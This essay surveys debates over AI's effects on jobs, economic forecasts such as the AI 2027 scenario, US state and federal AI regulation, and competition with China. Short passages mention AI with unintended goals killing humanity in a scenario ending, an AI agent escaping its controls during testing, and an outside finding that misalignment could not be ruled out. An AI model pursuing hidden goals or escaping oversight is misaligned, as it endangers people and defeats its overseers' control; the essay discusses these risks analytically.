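Pethokoukis has argued for years against forecasts of mass unemployment. In *The AI Revolution*, Pethokoukis (2024) recalled that Andrew Yang, then a presidential candidate, warned in 2018 that self-driving vehicles would put a million truck drivers out of work within a few years. He also discussed a 2013 estimate by Frey and Michael Osborne that 47 percent of American employment was at high risk of automation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers had labeled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then trained a program on those labels to rate about 700 occupations. When Pethokoukis wrote, unemployment was close to its lowest level in decades.

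In September, Pethokoukis (2026) returned to the subject of trucks in *What Robot Trucks Tells About the Future of AI and Jobs*, where he argued that forecasts of job loss that ignore real-world constraints and bottlenecks deserve "extreme skepticism." For example, FreightWaves' *Today's Pickup* reports an older study in which two government labor economists pointed out that truck drivers also load cargo and deal with customers, so some of the job would remain even if a computer did all the driving.

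Yang's forecast was wrong. Frey and Osborne's is harder to judge, because in 2013 they estimated which jobs computers might be able to do "perhaps a decade or two" ahead, and that period could run until 2033. Trucks also favor Pethokoukis's argument, because somebody has to build, insure and license a robot truck, and its mistakes can kill people. By contrast, a company can give every accountant an AI agent in a morning. Office work has bottlenecks too, such as deciding who is responsible for errors, but fewer of them are physical.

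Carollo and colleagues found small and mixed effects on jobs so far, with some evidence of harm to young workers and a few narrow occupations. A review of recent research for Brookings found the evidence inconclusive and judged it too early to claim harm to particular groups. This evidence is compatible with Pethokoukis's (2026) forecast in *AI and Jobs*. He expects disruption, but within a "dynamic, churning labor market that's familiar to workers," where millions of people leave jobs and start new ones every month.

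In November 2025, in *Thinking machines won't need us. And that's OK*, Pethokoukis (2025) imagined an economy in which AI can perform every productive task, so output grows with computing power and no longer depends on people. He was discussing a paper by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in the economy he describes "we would not be missed." Pethokoukis called this basically good news because of the abundance it would bring. He also acknowledged that human-level AI might not be possible this century or ever.

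The two positions are compatible, because the first is a forecast and the second describes what would follow if AI became far more capable. But his reasons for the forecast don't apply in the second case. In the contract example, people stay employed because four of the ten hours of work still require them. If AI could do all ten, only the supply of computers and customers' preference for a human would slow the change. Restrepo makes this explicit by separating "bottleneck" work, which growth requires, from "supplementary" work. In his model, machines eventually take over all the bottleneck work. So the forecast of a familiar labor market depends on AI not reaching that point for a long time. The examples of tractors and electric motors can't establish this, because neither could ever have done every task.

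In Restrepo's model, the share of income that goes to workers also falls toward zero. The actual share in the United States is lower than it was in the decades after the Second World War. That decline started long before ChatGPT, and AI has had such small effects on employment so far that it is hard to blame the decline mainly on AI replacing people. But it does show a gap in Pethokoukis's reassurance, because most people could keep their jobs in a labor market that feels familiar while the owners of companies and computers collect most of the new income.

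### What forecasters expect by 2030

Pethokoukis is one of many who expect little upheaval soon. *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) cites a survey from last spring by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. The survey covered economists, AI experts, the general public and "superforecasters," people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In each group, roughly four in five expected the end of 2030 to be much like 2026.

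People who expect gradual economic change can still expect AI to keep improving. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, collected between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, the economists gave a 47 percent chance to "moderate" progress by 2030, in which AI completes coding tasks that would take a person five days and runs research laboratories with some supervision. They gave another 14 percent to "rapid" progress, in which AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots can do nearly all household and industrial tasks. Yet the median forecast for economic growth in every group was 2.5 percent a year, compared with a typical baseline of 2 percent, according to the paper's abstract.

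The economists' reasons were much like Pethokoukis's. Some cited the decades that passed before electricity, cars and personal computers raised productivity, and others cited the years it takes to build power plants and data centers. Because they reasoned from the same history he did, their agreement supports his view less than one might expect from the number of economists.

The economists' forecasts for rapid progress are less comforting. They expect the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in 2050, with AI causing about half of the drop, or some 10 million lost jobs. They also expect the richest tenth to own 80 percent of the country's wealth. But they expect growth of only 3.5 percent a year, about the U.S. rate from 1992 to 2001. That seems low if machines can do nearly all industrial work, and the economists weren't confident in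 it either, with an 80 percent range for growth in 2050 that ran from 1 to 7 percent.

The survey also closed before much of this year's progress, including OpenAI's solution in September to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. In July, more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement called "We Must Act Now," which warned that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy on an unprecedented scale (Fortune 2026). Anton Korinek, one of the organizers, said the profession was "driving in the fog." A signatory could still think an ordinary 2030 is the most likely outcome, but would probably be concerned.

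### AI 2027, AI 2040 and automated research

The forecasts furthest from Pethokoukis's come from the AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, a fictional American company uses AI to do its AI research. Each generation of models helps build the next one faster, and superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027, during a race with China. The story has two endings. In one, the AI has goals its makers didn't intend and kills everyone with biological weapons. In the other, a committee drawn from the company and the government controls the AI, and life becomes wonderful in almost every way, though the committee could use loyal AIs to stay in power.

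*AI 2040* is the project's continuation of that scenario. In July, Pethokoukis (2026) objected in *Superintelligence soon* that its economic argument is weak even if one accepts its technological argument, and this made him doubt the policy recommendations that rest on the economic argument. He adapted a courtroom rule that lets jurors disregard the rest of a witness's testimony if they catch the witness in one material lie. He argued that readers can reasonably treat a whole scenario as absurd if one of its key premises is plainly absurd.

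The rule makes sense for witnesses, because a lie is evidence that the person is willing to lie. But a scenario is a chain of claims, and a bad premise undermines only the claims that depend on it. In its catastrophic ending, *AI 2027* makes the bold economic assumption that governments suspend ordinary rules in special economic zones so that AI can build robot factories very quickly. Pethokoukis's points about robots and bottlenecks are good reasons to doubt that. But the earlier step, in which AI automates AI research, requires only one AI company to reorganize itself, not hospitals, law firms or trucking companies. Few organizations are better placed to do so, since its staff know the tools best and already do most of their work on computers.

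This could also weaken the bottlenecks elsewhere. If automated research produced much better AI, that AI could take over more of the remaining 40 percent of the lawyer's job, or design better robots. Rinehart himself described AI as partly a "microscope," an invention that improves the process of invention and so might raise long-run growth.

In *AI 2027*, AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027 and the best human AI researchers within months. *AI 2027* treats these dates as uncertain. It relies heavily on the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete by itself, which is evidence of progress but a narrow basis for predicting when superintelligence will arrive.

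Pethokoukis's argument about bottlenecks also applies inside an AI company. If AI writes all the code instantly but researchers still wait weeks for experiments to run on a limited number of chips, the waiting limits the speedup, just as review limits the number of contracts. The scenario accounts for some of this, with automated coding at first making the fictional company's research only about four times faster. The speed of automated research therefore depends on how much of the work AI can't speed up, which outsiders know little about.

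Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out a view closer to Pethokoukis's in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They think AI could be as transformative as electricity, but that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations can change. They also argue that AI's benchmark scores are a poor guide to its usefulness in real work. If that remains true, the need for humans to decide which questions are worth pursuing could still limit the pace of research even after AI does all the programming. They want governments to make society more resilient to harm from AI rather than simply wait because change is slow.

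The productivity figures so far can't settle this disagreement. Pethokoukis, Narayanan and Kapoor could all have expected modest growth up to now. So could the AI Futures Project, because in its scenario the decisive changes happen inside a few companies before most of the economy has adopted much AI. Slow growth is good evidence against the prediction that AI would already have transformed the economy, but much weaker evidence about what will happen in 2028.

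## Regulation, state laws and competition with China

Nobody can say what AI will be able to do in two years, so a government that regulates it now must do so without knowing which harms to prevent. Bronwyn Howell thinks most AI regulation handles this uncertainty badly. Several of her AEI colleagues also distrust broad AI laws, but they disagree about whether any law should single out AI.

### Regulating what nobody can foresee

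AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI: This Time, It Really Is Different* (2024) argues that generative AI differs from older "big data" models, and that the European Union's AI Act still takes an approach suited to the older kind. A big data model, such as one that scores loan applications, does a narrow job, and engineers can keep testing it and making it more precise. A generative model such as ChatGPT or Claude can produce an almost endless variety of outputs, for purposes its developers never considered. The Act classifies applications by their anticipated risk and requires rigorous testing and approval before a high-risk one can be sold, much as American regulators do with drugs.

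In the podcast interview *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), Howell argued that the drug comparison fails. The people a medicine might harm are those who take it, and trials can find a safe dose. But the developer of an open-source model, which anyone can download and modify, doesn't control who uses it or what they build with it.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell, 2024) distinguishes risk from uncertainty. A regulator managing a risk knows what might go wrong and roughly how often. Under uncertainty, the regulator doesn't know the possible outcomes, so testing for known dangers can't rule out unknown ones. Howell accepts that some harm is inevitable while society learns about AI. She wants rules for particular uses of AI and ways to remedy the damage afterwards, arguably through insurance.

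AEI's *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025) cites as a warning a British law of 1865 that required someone to carry a red flag at least 60 yards ahead of any self-propelled vehicle. Parliament repealed it in 1896. The law sacrificed the new vehicles' main benefit, speed, to guard against a danger that came mostly from horses, which can bolt. Pedestrians also learned to watch for the flag, so they were unprepared for fast cars when it disappeared.

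This is a good argument against applying old rules to new technology. But Britain could tolerate learning from car accidents because each one killed only a few people. Howell's preference for insurance also conflicts with her premise. Insurers can price car policies because they have records of millions of crashes. If regulators can't foresee what generative AI will do, insurers can't either, and they will probably charge a great deal or exclude the strangest harms. Insurance should work well for a chatbot that gives customers wrong advice, once insurers have a few years of claims, but not for a disaster whose losses exceed the insurer's capital.

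Howell also told Pethokoukis that a Stanford tally found only 123 incidents of AI causing harm in 2023, which is tiny compared with how often AI is used. That is reassuring about everyday harms, but not very reassuring about the harms her report covers, which nobody has seen yet.

### The slowdown proposals of 2026

By the summer of 2026, people inside the AI industry were calling for regulation. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier," urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the government's help with a plan. Pethokoukis wondered in Faster, Please! whether the letters and the warnings from chief executives might produce a slowdown. He thought this prospect could explain why prediction markets'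 expected dates for artificial general intelligence kept getting later despite all the news of rapid progress.

In September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called for a slowdown, Howell (2026) replied in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?* that AI leaders "should look within for solutions" and not pass the problem to politicians. This argument has some merit, because a company that thinks its next model is too dangerous can decline to train it without anyone's permission.

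But its competitors may train theirs anyway. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus among the labs that none of them can risk slowing down alone. Suppose two labs would both prefer that both wait three months. Each would gain customers and researchers by going ahead if the other waited, and would lose even more by waiting if the other went ahead. Each does better by going ahead whatever the other does, so both go ahead. Looking within doesn't fix that, but a rule that applies to both labs could.

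Amodei proposed such rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier labs would have to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators, and the government could block risky training. A lab would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. Howell had raised a similar worry in 2024, telling Pethokoukis that compliance might cost so much that only the richest firms could take part. This is a serious objection to expensive audits if they apply to small developers, but a weaker one to the waiting period, which would mostly restrain the companies with the strongest models and give everyone else time to catch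 up.

Tom Wheeler takes the opposite position to Howell in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, a Brookings article arguing that AI labs need to be made to decide in the public interest. METR's finding that Anthropic's own risk report could not confidently rule out misalignment supports Wheeler, because it took an outside organization to point this out.

In December, Howell (2026) added in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing those of frontier models, and that developers "can't—and shouldn't" be expected to do it alone. She is right about many harms. A hospital regulator, for example, knows far more than an AI lab about how a wrong diagnosis hurts patients. But a criminal who uses a model to design a pathogen doesn't belong to a regulated industry, and an AI agent that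 escapes its controls during testing hasn't reached any industry yet. Only rules for the developer can deal with those cases early enough.

### The fight over preemption

Congress has come closer to blocking state regulation of AI than to passing its own. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) examines the first big attempt to block it, a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI rules in the 2025 budget bill. To fit the budget process, senators made the moratorium a condition of receiving federal money. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, cosponsored a five-year compromise and then turned against it. She said states must be able to protect their citizens until Congress passes laws on children's online safety and privacy. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

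Trump then tried to get the same result without Congress. According to National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026), he signed an executive order on December 11, 2025 that targeted state AI laws and used federal funding to pressure the states. The White House followed it in March with a framework for Congress. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) recounts the administration's first victory in court. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its AI Act in April, the Justice Department joined the case, and within days the court blocked the law. Colorado's legislature soon replaced it with a much narrower one. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the new law centers on telling consumers about AI and giving them meaningful human review.

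Jung nevertheless thinks that preempting the states will take a bipartisan deal. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of such a deal, the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it would also create a national framework to replace the laws it displaced. After the November elections, Londono wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), for the libertarian Cato Institute, that members of Congress want heavier regulation but would have to get it past Trump's veto. He hopes the result will be a light-touch law.

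States have gone ahead with their own AI regulation. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found that they were moving from sweeping bills to narrower ones on chatbots that talk to children, AI in the workplace and the prevention of catastrophes.

### Harper's mushy middle

Jim Harper leaned toward federal preemption of state AI laws, but he was unsure. In *AI Regulation, Preemption, and Democracy*, Harper (2024) described telling a House task force on AI that he was in the "mushy middle." He believes in keeping power close to the people, which favors the states, but he also thinks that different rules in every state damage a national market.

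For privacy law, Harper and Geoff Manne of the International Center for Law and Economics had proposed letting companies choose in their contracts which state's law applies. States would then compete to offer good law. Harper doubted that this approach would carry over directly to AI, and it would not help a person who has no contract with the company that harmed them.

A week after the Senate vote, he took a different position in AEI's *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025), concluding that neither the states nor Congress should regulate AI as such. He called "AI" a marketing term that legislators can't define, and challenged readers to explain how Colorado's definition excludes an ordinary light switch. He argued that the law should punish killing, fraud or discrimination whatever tool the wrongdoer used, as the common law already does. He thought federal AI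 regulation would be worse than state regulation in one respect, because Congress is slower to correct its mistakes.

The light switch example is a little unfair, because Colorado's definition covers machines that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, which a switch does not do. The original law also put its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Frontier models are even easier to define, because a rule can apply above a set amount of computing power. A federal reporting rule proposed under President Biden used such a threshold, and officials expected it to cover at most 15 companies.

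Harper's general principle is better than his example. Discrimination is wrong whether a manager or a program does it, and a separate statute for programs may add little. But an applicant whom a program rejects may never learn that a program was involved, and people can't sue over a wrong they don't know about. A law that requires companies to tell applicants would help them sue under the common law. Just Security counts nearly 100 AI measures across 38 states, so many legislators evidently think existing law falls short, though the count doesn't prove they are right.

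John Bailey, also at AEI, disagrees with Harper. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), he examines the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed for frontier models, which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This also fits Howell's argument about uncertainty, since regulators who can't predict what will go wrong have more reason to want reports of incidents.

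### What state laws cost

In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Will Rinehart (2025) asked three AI models to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours companies would need to comply with two California privacy rules and the proposed federal reporting rule. He then compared their answers with official estimates.

| Rule | Official first-year hours | Claude and Grok | ChatGPT |
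|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessments | 120 | 400–580 | 90–250 |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 450–730 | 80–300 |
| Federal reporting rule | 333 | 380–1,140 | 280 |

Rinehart concluded that officials may be systematically underestimating the burden, especially after the first year. California expected its risk assessments to take 18 to 36 hours in each later year, while the models' estimates ranged from 40 to 240 hours.

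He may be right, but the model can only guess at a compliance officer's workload, and he calls all the estimates "heroic." The official federal figure is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from dividing 5,000 hours among 15 companies. If the rule covered only five, each would need 1,000 hours, which is close to Claude's answer.

A bigger problem is that Rinehart's dollar totals are about ten times too high. He uses the state's numbers to put the ten-year cost of California's risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion. But those numbers are $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year, which adds up to $0.5 billion to $0.8 billion. His total for automated decisions, $18 billion to $28 billion, is too high by about the same factor.

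*The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) has a similar problem. It estimates that the bill, AB 1018, could cost a developer as much as $8.3 million over a decade, but the highest first-year cost from any model was $132,000. Even paying twice that every year for ten years would come to about $2.6 million.

The hour estimates are more useful, and they suggest that a law's breadth matters more than which government passes it. Rinehart's models estimated that complying with New York's RAISE Act, which covers frontier developers, would take a company between 1,070 and 2,810 hours in the first year. That is less than the work of one and a half full-time employees, which is trivial for a company that trains frontier models. California's privacy rules, by contrast, could reach more than 50,000 businesses, and the state's AB 1018 had a definition so wide that the State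 Water Board feared it would cover Excel workbooks. Rinehart's concern about small firms and community banks is a good reason to oppose laws like AB 1018, but not laws like the RAISE Act.

Complying with fifty different laws would cost more than complying with one. Consumer Federation of America (2025) replies that states enacted only 219 AI bills in 2025, about a fifth of those under consideration. The number of bills is a bad measure of the burden on business, because many concern the government's own use of AI. The burden on a developer depends on whether the laws that apply to it conflict. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds a broad consensus emerging on frontier regulation, though states still disagree on key definitions and on which companies to cover. A federal law could settle those definitions without abolishing the duties that state laws impose.

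For the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), too, the pressing question is how Congress should preempt the states. The answer should depend on what replaces the state laws. Three years under a decent national standard might be an improvement, but that would be a long time to go without any rules at the current pace of AI.

### The race with China

Opponents of regulation often cite competition with China. The full argument consists of three claims, and a person can accept any one without the others: the first country to reach artificial general intelligence will gain a lasting advantage, regulation would cause America to lose its lead, and export controls on advanced chips help protect that lead.

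Pethokoukis titled a September 2026 post *Losing the AGI Race to China Would Be Bad*, and Kevin Frazier cited a 2025 AEI op-ed by Hal Brands, *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China*, in testimony to the House. Losing could be bad but temporary. A lead would be most likely to last if AI automated AI research, because the country in front could then pull further ahead. But Rinehart's history of electric factories suggests that if the gains go to whoever reorganizes around a technology, a country that gets it a year late but adopts it faster may come out ahead. Cyberattacks and weapons are the main exception, since an army can use a powerful system long before the rest of the economy has adapted to it.

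Phil Gramm, the former Republican senator from Texas, and Brian Gross argued in AEI's *American Exceptionalism Will Win AI*, in November 2026, that America can secure its lead by preserving economic freedom, competitive markets and "the world's best talent." Frazier and Adam Thierer had argued against state laws in particular, warning that a patchwork of them could undermine American innovation as competition with China intensifies. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, a 2025 op-ed, replies that Frazier and Thierer exaggerate the costs of regulation and minimize the costs of having none. Rinehart's figures for compliance hours support the op-ed on frontier laws, because they amount to only one or two more compliance officers at each leading lab, which is not enough to make any country lose a technological race.

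Amodei's waiting period could matter much more. If America were six months ahead and China didn't wait, one 90-day wait would use up half the lead, and a second would use up the rest. Export controls could lengthen the lead, because training frontier models takes many advanced chips and denying them to China should slow its labs. A longer lead would let American labs spend more time on safety, so people who favor caution have a reason to support the controls too. But controls also give China a strong reason to build its own chips, so the lead they protect may not last.

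The usual objection to this is that racing makes an accident more likely, because each side cuts corners to stay ahead. Suppose a slowdown would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2 percentage points and raise the chance that China wins the race by 20. The slowdown would be worthwhile if the catastrophe were more than ten times as bad as losing the race, as anyone thinking of human extinction will believe it is. But if China's AI would be just as dangerous as America's, an American slowdown alone might hardly lower the risk, and this argument for it would fail.

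In their 2023 AEI article against the pause, Brent Orrell, Thierer and Chris Meserole warned that a unilateral halt might erode America's advantages, and recalled that the Soviet Union ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced ahead with its program. They are right that a promise alone isn't enough, but that treaty had no system of inspections. The program also hurt the Soviets themselves when anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people. An agreement on AI might be easier to check, because frontier training needs big data centers full of specialized chips, which are harder to hide than vats of bacteria.
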